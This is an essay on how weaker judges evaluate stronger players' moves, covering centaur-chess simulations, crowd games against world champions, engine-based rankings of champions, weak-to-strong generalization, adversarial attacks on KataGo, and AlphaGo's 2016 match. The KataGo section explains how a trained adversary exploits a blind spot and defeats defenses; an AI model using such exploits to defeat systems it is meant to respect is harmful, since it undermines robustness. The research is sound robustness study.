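### A perfect chooser, an expert and a trained one

Computer simulations can measure how much a team can gain from choosing between moves, because researchers can swap the chooser and replay the same openings. Shoresh and Loewenstein paired a version of Maia that imitates players rated about 1900 with a network from Leela, both running without search. When they disagreed, a third program chose between their moves. The opponent was Stockfish, searching only one half-move deep. Each team played 1,000 games, playing both colors from each of 500 opening positions.

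The table gives the results for a team whose two members were about equally strong. The researchers reported the scores, and the Elo differences are calculated from them using the formula.

| Who chose | Score | Elo gain over Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Leela alone) | 35.2% | −35 |
| Nobody (Maia alone) | 40.0% | 0 |
| Expert, searching one half-move deep | 47.8% | 55 |
| Expert, best result with deeper search | 50.1% | 71 |
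| Trained chooser | 54.4% | 101 |
| Approximate oracle | 79.9% | 310 |

Choosing at random gave a score between Leela's and Maia's. This result agrees with Althöfer's coin-toss experiment and is much better evidence because it comes from far more games.

The researchers used an oracle to estimate how well a perfect chooser could do. Whenever Maia and Leela disagreed, the oracle played out the rest of the game after each of the two moves, with the better team member playing against an exact copy of the opponent, and picked the move with the better result. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe its score as a lower bound on the best possible score, because it tried only one continuation per move.

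However, the oracle sets too high a standard for judges. It had access to this opponent's exact replies, so it could choose an inferior move that happened to lead the opponent into a mistake, which no one could foresee from the board alone. The 310 points therefore combine the value of judging moves well with the value of predicting one particular opponent, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

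The expert was a stronger version of Stockfish, which scored both proposals and picked the one with the higher score. At its best, it achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that the oracle did. Letting it search much deeper made little difference. At a depth of 15, it would have scored 94.2% against the same opponent playing its own moves, but as a chooser it never scored above 50.1%. Althöfer was in the same situation in 1985, when he had to choose among moves from machines weaker than himself.

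Part of this loss comes from having two mediocre moves to choose from. Shoresh and Loewenstein also note a familiar problem with engine scores, that the expert engine rated each move as if the engine itself would play the rest of the game.

The trained chooser received the board position but not the two proposed moves, and it output only "Maia" or "Leela". The researchers took positions where Maia and Leela proposed different moves, played the game out from each move, and trained the network on which team member's move had led to the better result. After several rounds of this training, it beat the expert by a statistically significant margin.

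Shoresh and Loewenstein examined the network to see whether it had learned to judge moves. It gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to others, although no one had programmed in how the pieces move. But it gave no extra weight to the squares involved in Maia's or Leela's proposals. Apparently it had learned instead in which kinds of position each player was more reliable.

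The network's skill at choosing between Maia and Leela was hard to reduce to rules. The researchers compared positions where it chose Maia with those where it chose Leela, using features such as material, pawn structure and the number of legal moves. None of these features separated the two groups well. A second network that was given only these features scored about 47%, better than Maia alone, but a simple weighted sum of them always chose the same player.

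None of this tests a human weaker than the players proposing the moves, since the expert was far stronger than both of them and the trained chooser could not play chess at all. But the trained chooser shows that good choices don't require good judgment of moves. Althöfer had tested his programs intensively before using them, so he may have learned when to trust each one, as the trained chooser did. His estimated gain of 200 points is about twice the trained chooser's and nearly three times the expert's. The teams and opponents were too different for a strict comparison, but the larger gain adds to the suspicion that some of it came from his control of the clock and the openings, or from an error in the programs' ratings.

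The simulations also help explain why centaurs lost their advantage. Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three successively stronger versions of Leela, keeping Maia the same and strengthening the opponent to match Leela. With the first, the expert and the trained chooser both still improved on Leela alone, and this time the expert did better of the two. With the two strongest versions, neither helped. The oracle still did considerably better than Leela alone, though it rarely chose Maia's move. Maia evidently still proposed a few valuable moves, but the expert and the trained chooser failed to identify them.

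### Crowds against world champions

A vote is another way for weaker players to choose among stronger players' suggestions. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played White in a game against "the World" on a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part, and Black played whichever move got the most votes. Four young players (Étienne Bacrot, Florin Felecan, Irina Krush and Elisabeth Pähtz) published recommendations before each vote. Voters could also choose other moves, discuss the position on a public forum and use engines, which were much weaker then than they are today.

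The game lasted four months. On move 10 Krush recommended moving the queen to e6, where it attacked two pawns. The move was a new idea in a known opening, and the voters chose it. Kasparov later said that he lost control of the game at that point. He eventually won in 62 moves, after an endgame so complicated that strong players disagreed for a long time about whether Black could have drawn.

The voters, most of them far weaker than Kasparov, followed Krush's recommendations almost without exception from move 10 until move 51. Their votes don't show whether they worked through her analysis each time and found it convincing, or learned to trust her and stopped checking. The game is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that weaker players can recognize good moves.

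The voters who favored Krush were not choosing by title or rating, because Bacrot was already a grandmaster and clearly the strongest of the four advisers. Krush stood out for the amount of analysis she published and for working closely with people on the forum. Many voters could follow a line she gave and see that an obvious objection had an answer, which is much easier than assessing the move alone. They could also notice which adviser kept answering objections, which would be a way to recognize a good adviser without knowing the best move in a given position.

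The end of the game shows how much the World depended on Irina Krush. On move 51 the vote went against her recommendation, and a participant later claimed to have stuffed the ballot. On move 58 her recommendation did not appear on the site in time, and the voters chose a queen move that lost within four moves. Black's position was probably already lost, though, and one move without her advice is too little evidence to judge how well the voters could choose on their own.

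In 2025 more than 143,000 people played a similar game on Chess.com as a team called the World, against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. Carlsen had White, and each side had 24 hours per move. They played freestyle chess, a variant with a shuffled back row that is unrelated to the freestyle tournaments for centaurs. Chess.com had predicted that Carlsen would win easily, but the World forced a draw by repetition on move 32, after about six weeks. Carlsen said that the World had played soundly from the start.

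Chess.com forbids engine help, but it could not monitor 143,000 people at home. If honest votes were split among several reasonable moves, a minority who cheated and all voted for the engine's choice could decide the result.

Even an honest crowd can choose better than its members. Shoresh and Loewenstein mention the classic jury theorem, which says that a majority is right more often than a single voter if each voter is right more than half the time and they err independently. Suppose that 1,001 people vote between two moves and each has a 55% chance of picking the better one. The majority will then be right about 99.9% of the time. If a tempting but bad move lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong about 99.9% of the time. Voters who read the same forum don't err independently, so the real benefit is smaller. Still, a crowd that draws with Carlsen may consist of people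 who each choose between good moves only a little better than chance.

To test whether voters recognize good moves, an experimenter could hide who recommended each one, as Bouacida and colleagues did with position evaluations. Neither match against the World did this.

People also judge a partner by the result of the game. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* describes an experiment with eight players rated from 400 to 2200. On every turn, the player either named a type of piece for a program to move or moved a piece of the type that the program named. The program was a version of Maia that plays at about 1500, but the players did not know its strength. Those who won their game trusted it more than the others did. Some took its unexpected moves as a sign of superior insight, while others found them frustrating.

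## Chess and Go programs as judges

The club players and voters in the matches differed in strength in ways nobody could control. A researcher can set a program's strength as a judge by limiting how far it searches, then have stronger and weaker versions judge the same moves.

### Ranking world champions with a weaker program

One such test began as an attempt to identify the best chess player of all time. Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, used the program Crafty to grade the moves that 14 world champions, from Wilhelm Steinitz to Vladimir Kramnik, had played in title matches. The sample contained 1,397 games and more than 37,000 positions. Crafty searched 12 half-moves ahead in most positions and 13 in endgames, then followed any unfinished exchanges of pieces to their end.

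A champion's score was the average error per move, measured against Crafty's first choices. Guid and Bratko started at move 12 of each game because recent champions know far more about openings. They also left out moves where both evaluations put the same side more than two pawns ahead, since a player who is clearly winning often prefers a safe move to the best one.

| Champion | Average error, in centipawns |
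|---|---|
| Capablanca | 10.1 |
| Kramnik | 10.6 |
| Karpov | 12.8 |
| Kasparov | 12.9 |
| Fischer | 13.8 |
| Tal | 14.9 |
| Euwe | 17.8 |
| Steinitz | 23.0 |

José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, came first, which surprised many readers. He also played the simplest positions, as measured by how much Crafty's choice of best move changed as it searched deeper. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Kramnik came first.

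Crafty's rating was about 2620, well below many of the champions' ratings. Søren Riis, a computer scientist who had once played at about 2300, criticized the method in ChessBase's *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006). He argued that it measured how closely each champion's play resembled Crafty's. If Guid and Bratko had ranked chess programs the same way, Crafty would have come first by definition, and much stronger programs would have lost points wherever they found better moves than Crafty did.

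Riis gave examples of strong moves that Crafty marked down. In a 2001 game against Nigel Short, Garry Kasparov played a crushing bishop move that may have been the only way to win. Crafty, searching 12 half-moves ahead, scored it more than two pawns below its own top move and did not rank it among its 20 best. It also penalized Bobby Fischer 0.41 pawns for a rook capture that, according to Riis, was the only clear way to win. Riis compared Crafty to a tone-deaf judge choosing the greatest composer. Neither game came from a title match, so neither affected the ranking, but similar moves in title matches could have.

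Guid and Bratko replied, with Aritz Pérez, in *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of Chess Champions?* (2007). To test whether a weaker judge would change the ranking, they ranked the champions again at every search depth from 2 to 12 half-moves. A 1982 experiment had found that searching one half-move deeper made a program more than 200 rating points stronger. The gain shrinks at greater depths, but a program that looks 2 half-moves ahead is still far weaker than one that looks 12 ahead.

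Capablanca and Kramnik stayed at the top and Max Euwe and Steinitz at the bottom at nearly every search depth. The researchers also drew 100 random samples of 500 positions per player, and Capablanca had the best average score in 96 of them. The order in the middle was less stable. In the journal version of the paper, Guid, Pérez and Bratko (2008) limited their claim to pairs of players whose scores differed significantly. They concluded that a judge does not have to be stronger than the players in such a pair to rank them sensibly.

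Individual verdicts were much less stable than the ranking. In one position from the 1961 title match, Mikhail Tal moved a knight to c7 and later won the game. Crafty chose a bishop capture when it searched 11 half-moves ahead and Tal's move when it searched 12 ahead. Across all depths, it had four different first choices, and the size of the advantage it reported shrank from 1.46 pawns to 0.07.

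### How a fallible judge can rank players correctly

Guid, Pérez and Bratko explained the stable ranking with a simple model. In every position there is one best move and N inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability P and the judge finds it with probability J. Each picks one of the inferior moves at random the rest of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The judge credits the player whenever the two agree, which happens with probability

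P′ = P × J + (1 − P) × (1 − J) / N

The second term covers cases in which the judge and the player choose the same bad move. Suppose N is 10, the judge finds the best move 70% of the time, and three players find it 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The judge's estimates for them will be 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three estimates are far too low, but they rank the players correctly. Being exactly as strong as the judge does not raise the third player's score.

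The formula also shows how weak the judge can be. P′ rises with P whenever J > (1 − J) / N, which simplifies to J > 1 / (N + 1). With 11 moves to choose from, blind guessing finds the best one about 9% of the time, and any judge who does better than that will eventually rank the players correctly.

A weak judge needs many more moves to tell the 90% player from the 80% player, though. The last column of the next table gives the author's own calculation of how many positions from each player are needed for the expected difference between them to just reach the usual 95% standard.

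| Judge finds the best move | Credit to the 90% player | Credit to the 80% player | Positions needed from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 90.0% | 80.0% | About 100 |
| 70% of the time | 63.3% | 56.6% | About 410 |
| 20% of the time | 18.8% | 17.6% | About 7,900 |

The same model shows that a single verdict is weak evidence about a move unless the player's strength is known. The 70% judge disagrees with 36.7% of the best player's moves. That player finds the best move and the judge disagrees in 27% of all positions (0.9 × 0.3), so the player is right in about 74% of their disagreements. For a poor player who finds the best move only 20% of the time, the figure is 7%. A judge who overrules a much stronger player will usually be wrong, even if the same judge can rank players well.

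### When the judge's errors favor one style

Riis disputed the model's assumption that the judge's errors are independent of the player's choices. If a program systematically misses a certain kind of attack, it will consistently underrate a player who specializes in that attack, and analyzing more games will not correct the bias.

Suppose Crafty wrongly counted each deep sacrifice as an error of two pawns (200 centipawns). The gap between Capablanca and Kasparov was 2.8 centipawns a move, so about 1.4 such sacrifices per hundred moves would explain all of it. Kasparov could plausibly have played that many, so Crafty's ranking is poor evidence that Capablanca was more accurate. Explaining the gap between Capablanca and Steinitz this way would require Steinitz to have played more than six per hundred moves, which is much harder to believe.

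Stronger programs later gave results that fit this estimate. According to Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3 all ranked Capablanca above Euwe and Euwe above Steinitz at every search depth. When Guid and Bratko repeated the whole study with Rybka 3, Kasparov moved ahead of Anatoly Karpov, and Fischer did significantly better than before. So Riis was probably right that the choice of judge affects some players more than others, but wrong that Crafty's ranking was worthless.

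*Chess Performance Benchmarking*, which covers research on rating players by their moves, says that Crafty's success is counterintuitive and needs justification, and notes that the ranking varied with search depth. Since then, researchers have mostly avoided the problem by using stronger programs as judges. For example, Jean-Marc Alliot ran a strong engine on 640 processors to analyze over two million positions from 26,000 of the champions' games (Friedel 2017, *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*).

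Another check is whether the same patterns appear when different engines judge the moves. Regan and colleagues limited the search of their four engines so that each played at a rating of roughly 2700. All four showed a similar rise in human error as either side's advantage grew. This agreement makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one program's quirks, although it cannot reveal a mistake that all four share.

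In *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020), an engine of roughly human strength chose a move in each position from about 2,000 professional games, and a far stronger engine graded both that move and the human's. Players who were behind departed more often from the weaker engine's choice, and these departures were associated with better play. Players who were ahead also departed from it, but with worse results. A judge of similar strength to the players who counted every disagreement as a mistake would have predictably marked down those who were defending well.

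The practical approach is to collect many engine verdicts before acting on them. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (Zhou, Fu and Yang, 2026) proposes a rating system that does this during a game. Zhou and colleagues treat each move's score as weak evidence about the player, even though their engine judges the quality of moves well. After each move, the system compares the player's error with the normal error for that player's rating and adds the result to a running total. It corrects the rating only when the total passes a set limit, so one bad move rarely changes the rating but a run of them does. Zhou and colleagues report that their ratings follow changes in skill faster than ordinary Elo ratings.

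### Moves that people call brilliant

Exceptional moves are the hardest for a weaker judge to recognize, because they may look like blunders. Chess writers mark such moves with two exclamation points. In *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024) tried to predict which moves would get this mark, and tested whether a low score from a weak engine helped predict it.

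Zaidi and Guerzhoy collected 8,574 games from the most popular user-annotated collections on the chess site Lichess. Users had marked 820 moves as brilliant, 1,637 as good with a single exclamation point, and 4,518 in other ways that did not mean "bad". They analyzed the positions with Leela, an engine far stronger than any human, and with a version of Maia that plays at a rating of about 1900. Each engine searched five times, examining between 10 and 100,000 positions. They then trained a neural network on the engines' evaluations and on the shape of the searches, such as how many good alternatives each engine found.

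The network was right 79% of the time on a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It identified 71% of the brilliant moves and correctly rejected 85% of the others. More of its "brilliant" labels would be wrong in ordinary games, where brilliant moves are rare. Brilliant moves made up about 12% of the marked moves in the annotated games, and at that rate only about 39% of the moves the network labeled brilliant would have that mark.

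Zaidi and Guerzhoy tested how the trained network responded to low scores from Maia, the weaker engine. They replaced Maia's evaluation after each move with the lowest possible value and left everything else unchanged. The predicted chance that the move was brilliant rose by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, a statistically reliable but tiny effect. The result is hard to interpret because the change produced combinations of scores that the network had probably never seen in training.

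Their simplest models give a clearer comparison.

| Evaluations given to the model | Leela only | Maia only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the longest search | 61% | 58% | 61% |
| From all five searches | 65% | 65% | 68% |

Adding Maia to Leela gained three percentage points with evaluations from all five searches, but nothing with only the final evaluations. How an evaluation changes during the search therefore seems to matter more than how low the weaker engine's final evaluation is. Brilliant moves tended to get poor evaluations when the engines had examined only 10 positions, and better ones as the search went on. Maia's evaluations of them stayed lower than Leela's even after the longest search.

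The labels come from anonymous users of unknown strength, who could have known how the game ended, read other people's comments or checked the move with an engine. The experiment therefore shows which moves people admire after the fact, but not that they would have recognized those moves during the game.

When a move looks bad at first, a weaker judge can't tell from that alone whether it is a blunder or a brilliant move, though among ordinary players blunders are far more common. The judge can learn more by analyzing further to see whether the move starts to look better, or by asking the stronger player for the line that justifies it. If the move still looks bad, the best remaining evidence is the player's record, as in the earlier example with 74% and 7%. A judge who accepts the move because of the record may be deciding sensibly, but has not recognized that the move is good.

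### Learning from a weaker model's moves

A weak judge's answers could be used to train a stronger player, instead of to approve each move, in the hope that the student ends up better than the teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tried this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know whether people could train AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model in place of the people. Chess puzzles were one of their three types of task.

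Each puzzle had a position and a correct first move. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and then had it answer a new set of puzzles. They used these answers, including all the wrong ones, to train a larger model. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the original training of the largest took about ten million times as much computation as that of the smallest.

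The researchers then measured the share of the performance gap recovered:

share recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

In an invented example, if the teacher solved 20% of the puzzles, the student 36%, and the copy trained on correct answers 60%, the student would have closed 16 of the 40 points between the teacher and the copy, so the share would be 40%. If the student only imitated its teacher, the share would be zero.

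There was reason to expect the larger model to do more than copy, because it had probably learned a good deal of chess in its original training. The weak answers might only have to show it what the task was. Students did outperform their teachers in nearly all the experiments, but in chess the result depended heavily on the difference in size between the two. A student could recover more than 40% of the gap when its teacher was only slightly smaller, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers.

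For a given teacher, the share also fell as the student got larger. On language tasks such as sentiment classification, it rose with the student's size and often exceeded 50% for the largest students. The share can fall even if larger students play no worse. If the student in the example above still solved 36% but the copy trained on correct answers solved 84%, the share would drop from 40% to 25%. But the accuracy curves in chess also flattened out, and Burns and colleagues thought that some of the largest students might have done worse than smaller ones.

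The researchers got better results by adding two intermediate models. The smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, which taught the final student. This helped most with the largest students, whose accuracy now kept rising with size. The same method brought only small gains on language tasks and none on the third task, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

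The students' mistakes resemble those of a biased judge. Students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have learned some of the errors. Burns and colleagues also found signs in other experiments that students did better when the teacher's errors were hard to imitate. Scattered errors may partly cancel out in training, as they do when Crafty grades thousands of moves, but students can learn consistent errors.

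The teacher in this experiment never saw a move that the stronger model proposed. It found moves itself, and the student learned from them. The result therefore shows how much a weak player's own answers can teach, but it is little evidence of whether that player could recognize a better answer. Burns and colleagues also warned that their models had already learned from text written by people, including people better at the tasks than the weak teachers. A system better than every human at a task would not have had such examples.

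These results are three years old and describe the models of 2023. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4. *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reported the same pattern in chess, with a high share recovered across small gaps and a lower share across large ones. It is hard to count as an independent confirmation because it used the same three types of task, including the ChatGPT preference task for which OpenAI had used private data.

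### Go groups that a superhuman program misjudged

A much stronger player can also misjudge a position that a weaker one gets right. The best-known case involves KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any professional. Like AlphaGo, it combines search with policy and value networks.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was running at settings strong enough to beat any human. But it was otherwise a poor Go player that amateurs could easily beat.

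The attack relied on a rare arrangement of stones. In Go, a connected group is safe if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. The attacking program first built a small safe group and let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then slowly surrounded the ring from the outside. The ring did not have two eyes, so it was in danger, but KataGo kept evaluating its position as winning and played elsewhere. By the time its evaluation changed, the stones could not be saved.

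A competent amateur can see the danger by looking for eyes and counting the empty points next to the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method from the attacking program's games. He then used it, without a computer's help, to win 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that played on a public Go server. The same kind of attack worked against other leading programs.

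Pelrine's success shows that a human can understand and exploit the weakness. Amateurs might not have found it on their own, since the researchers needed a program to discover it. Once they knew about it, though, amateurs could judge these positions better than a program that would beat them in any normal game.

The problem was hard to fix. KataGo's developers added positions of this type to its training, which protected it against the original attack, but Wang and colleagues found that a modified attack could still succeed. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on hand-made examples of the problem, repeatedly training against new attackers, and using a different neural network design. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none stopped an attacker newly trained against the improved program. Most of the successful new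 attacks were variations on the encircled ring.

### Chess fortresses

Chess engines have a similar weakness with fortresses, which are positions where the weaker side cannot be driven out however much material the stronger side has. For example, White has a king, an h-pawn and a light-squared bishop against a lone black king on h8. The pawn can only become a queen on h8, a dark square that the bishop can never attack, so White cannot force the king out of the corner and the game is a draw.

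Engines handle this example easily, since tablebases cover it. They have more trouble with positions that have too many pieces for a tablebase. The physicist Roger Penrose publicized one such position in 2017. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against a white king and four pawns. But the queen and rooks are stuck behind blocked pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White can draw by moving the king from one light square to another. Engines of the time evaluated the position as an easy win for Black.

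Searching further does not help the engine much. Black is still far ahead in material in every position it reaches, so working backwards from those positions gives the same wrong answer. A draw under the fifty-move rule may be 100 half-moves away, beyond the range of an ordinary search. A human can instead reason that no black piece can ever get out or attack a light square. This argument is a short proof that covers every possible continuation, and most chess positions have no such proof.

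Tom Zahavy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to reduce such blind spots in *Diversifying AI* (2023). They trained a version of AlphaZero to act as a team of players with different styles, so that one might find an idea the others missed. The team solved twice as many difficult puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero, including positions like Penrose's. Choosing the best team member for each opening also made the program about 50 Elo points stronger.

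A 50-point gain is modest compared with twice as many puzzles solved, because these puzzles seldom come up in games and a rating mostly reflects common positions. Suppose a program always loses when a certain shape appears, which happens by chance in one game out of 10,000. Fixing the fault would raise the program's rating against equal opponents by less than a tenth of a point. Its creators would be unlikely to notice the fault from game results, and a program that learned by playing itself would rarely meet the shape in training.

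An opponent who knows the fault can create that shape in almost every game. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo. No set of Elo ratings can describe this cycle, because each player would need a higher rating than the one it beats.

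## How professionals judged AlphaGo's moves in 2016

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Go program built by the Google company DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, and won four. Commentators, including some of the world's best players, gave opinions on the program's moves before they knew how each game would end. Same-day reports preserve many of these opinions, though the match was not designed as a test of judgment.

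### Forecasts from the October games

AlphaGo had already beaten one professional, the European champion Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match in October 2015. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. Fan was a 2-dan professional then ranked 633rd in the world, while Lee held the top rank of 9 dan, so the match did not show how AlphaGo would do against a much stronger player.

Professionals studied the games and were not very impressed. Michael Redmond, an American 9 dan who later commented on the Lee match in English, told the American Go E-Journal that he had found AlphaGo's openings too orthodox, and too simple for Black given that White receives 7.5 extra points for moving second. Lee told Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, that the games did not quite show the level needed to play him, according to Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of a documentary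 about the match. Lee expected to win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1.

Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, said that professionals had given the program a 5% to 10% chance in each game, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. If the five games were independent, those odds would have given AlphaGo a 0.1% to 0.9% chance of winning the match. The games were not really independent, since anyone who had underestimated the program would be wrong about all five.

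A few people were less certain. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that Hajin Lee, a professional player and secretary-general of the International Go Federation, thought the two sides had equal chances. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose team had solved checkers, compared AlphaGo to an inexperienced child prodigy and expected Lee to win.

The forecasts were badly wrong, but the professionals may have judged the October games fairly well. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* reports that stronger programs later found that AlphaGo had missed useful exchanges and ignored urgent points, and that Fan had played better than it did in parts of some games.

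The program that came to Seoul had trained for about five more months. Hassabis told Lee that it had become significantly stronger but would not say by how much. Lee knew about the extra training but thought a few months were too short for the program to catch up with him. He underestimated how fast a program can improve, and expertise in Go does not help much with that estimate. Lee never played the October version, so there is no way to tell how much of his error came from misjudging its moves.

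### Move 37 of game 2

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Go players name points by column, A to T from left to right (skipping I), and by row, counting up from 1 at the bottom. According to the blog post *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, written when AlphaGo led 2–0, Lee had just played Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, to claim territory there. Redmond suggested P7 as a more normal reply, because it would support the black stones at the lower right. AlphaGo played P10.

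This is a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone on the side toward the center. It presses the enemy stone toward the edge, giving up territory there in return for influence over the center. Against a stone on the third line, the opponent gets the two rows underneath. Lee's stone was on the fourth line, so the move offered him three rows, or 50% more territory. Most players thought this was too much to give up. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes initially taking P10 for a beginner's move that let White secure the whole right side.

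One poster in emeraldemon's forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind* recalled that the professional Takemiya had played similar moves even higher, on the sixth line, when building a large center.

On the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) listed AlphaGo's departures from professional habit in *AlphaGo Don't Care*. At move 13, AlphaGo left the bottom of the board without making the usual extension. At move 15, it played a peep, a threat to cut two stones apart, which professionals usually save for much later. Kierulf thought moves 29 and 37 later made the whole plan work, and noted that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area.

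The best-known reaction to move 37, "I thought it was a mistake", came from Chris Garlock, the managing editor of the American Go E-Journal, though many accounts credit it to Redmond, his fellow English commentator. In a press report from Seoul at the time, one of the two, a very strong player, called the move very surprising, and the other then said he had thought it was a mistake. Redmond was the strong player, so the second remark was Garlock's. One of the accounts that credit Redmond, *Game 2 · Move 37*, also puts the stone on K10, the center of the board, instead of on the fifth line.

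Garlock's comment on move 37, the most famous verdict on the move, was probably not about its quality. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that Redmond thought someone had relayed the wrong move, and according to Inverse, the announcers suspected that Aja Huang, the DeepMind engineer placing AlphaGo's stones, had made an error. A commentator who thinks a stone was put on the wrong point by mistake has not yet considered whether it is good there.

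Other live comments were cautious. In the documentary, one commentator calls the move exciting and original, while another says he does not know whether it is good or bad. A poster in the forum thread also passed on a rumor that the leading Chinese professional Gu Li and others had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves as the work of a much lower-ranked professional, but the poster did not know whether it was this move.

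Fan, who had become an adviser to DeepMind, told a reporter that the move had seemed odd at first. About ten seconds later, he said, he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. If he remembered this correctly, he recognized the strength of a move he would never have played. But he gave this account after AlphaGo had won, and months of playing against the program had prepared him better than the commentators.

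The documentary suggests that Lee had already gone out to smoke when AlphaGo moved, contrary to a story that he left the room in shock. After he returned, he thought for between 12 and just over 15 minutes, depending on the account, of the about 95 he had left. Motherboard reported that he said after the game that at no moment had he thought AlphaGo's moves unreasonable. His long think is better evidence than this remark because it came before the result. He evidently took the move seriously, though that does not mean he thought it was good.

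Overall, the reports describe surprise and uncertainty more than confident rejection. None of these professionals seems to have expected the move, but few are on record calling it bad during the game.

Later analysis supports the move. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played one exchange first and then the same move. AI Sensei does not say how much higher KataGo rated it than the alternatives.

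Accounts differ on whether the move won the game. In text for a 2019 exhibition at the Barbican Centre, Hassabis called it critical and decisive. But *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* cites an expert commentary according to which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Redmond said the day after the game that he had given Lee a pretty good chance until the middle game.

### What "one in ten thousand" meant

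Many accounts add that move 37 had a probability of one in ten thousand. Google DeepMind describes this as the chance "of being used", without saying by whom. It was AlphaGo's estimate of the chance that a human would play the move, not AlphaGo's chance of winning or the chance that the move was good. In the documentary, a member of the team says he looked up the figure after the professional commentators almost unanimously said no human would have chosen the move. Fan gave the same explanation in the Barbican exhibition.

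The estimate came from the policy network, which DeepMind had trained to imitate human players. About 325 points were still empty, so a random move would have landed on P10 about once in 325 tries. The network gave the move a probability roughly 30 times lower, evidently because it had learned that strong humans avoid such moves.

AlphaGo played P10 anyway because the policy network only guides the search. Maddison explained that the program can override the network's human-like bias when it finds moves that lead to better outcomes. The programmers told Redmond that P10 had been at the edge of what AlphaGo searched until analysis of the variations moved it to the top.

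The figure is therefore about finding moves. It suggests that very few people would have thought of P10, but it does not measure how many would have preferred it to P7 if shown both.

### Slack moves and close games

Commentators also noticed that AlphaGo sometimes played slow moves that seemed to give points away, which Go players call slack. A member of the AlphaGo team explained during the broadcast of game 2 that the program maximizes its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so a slow-looking move may be a sign that it estimates this probability to be high.

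If a safe move won 95 games in 100, always by half a point, and an ambitious move won 85 in 100 by 15 points, AlphaGo would choose the safe one. A commentator counting points would correctly say that this choice gave up more than 14 points, but would be wrong about which move was more likely to win.

In the documentary, a commentator on game 1 calls one of AlphaGo's moves its first clear mistake. Shortly afterwards, after a count of the territory shows AlphaGo ahead, somebody says the move only looked like a mistake.

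This explanation is easy to overuse, because it can excuse almost any bad move. It holds only if the program was ahead and the slow move was safer. The commentators could not see AlphaGo's estimates, so they had to judge for themselves who was winning.

Professionals often found AlphaGo's moves hard to judge. Late in game 1, Redmond said that the game was still "very close", according to Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion*. Hassabis, whose team could see the program's estimates, was shaking his head, and Lee then resigned. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that, according to Hassabis, AlphaGo's estimates indicated a win from about halfway through game 2, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead.

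Redmond may still have been right that game 1 was close if he was judging by points. A one-point lead near the end of a game is very small, but it may be almost certain to win. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* pointed out that no one could check AlphaGo's estimates independently at the time. According to Go Magic, modern programs also rate AlphaGo's position as comfortable from early in game 1.

The professionals also disagreed about why Lee lost game 2. Redmond blamed a few slack moves by Lee in the middle game. The Korean 9 dan Yoo Changhyuk blamed mistakes Lee made when short of time, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). Myungwan Kim, another 9 dan, reportedly found no errors by Lee except perhaps a missed chance to start a ko fight. Lee himself said he had never felt ahead, which is closer to AlphaGo's evaluation than to that of the experts who thought he was winning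 for part of the game.

### Move 78 and AlphaGo's mistakes

The best-known human move of the match came in game 4, which Lee won. AlphaGo, playing Black, had surrounded a large area and was about ten points ahead, according to Go Magic. Lee's move 78 was a wedge, a stone placed between two black stones, inside that area. AlphaGo answered badly, and its position soon collapsed.

Redmond called the wedge "really brilliant" on the day. But after studying the game overnight, he became convinced that the move did not work and had won only because AlphaGo replied with a fatal mistake (Garlock 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*).

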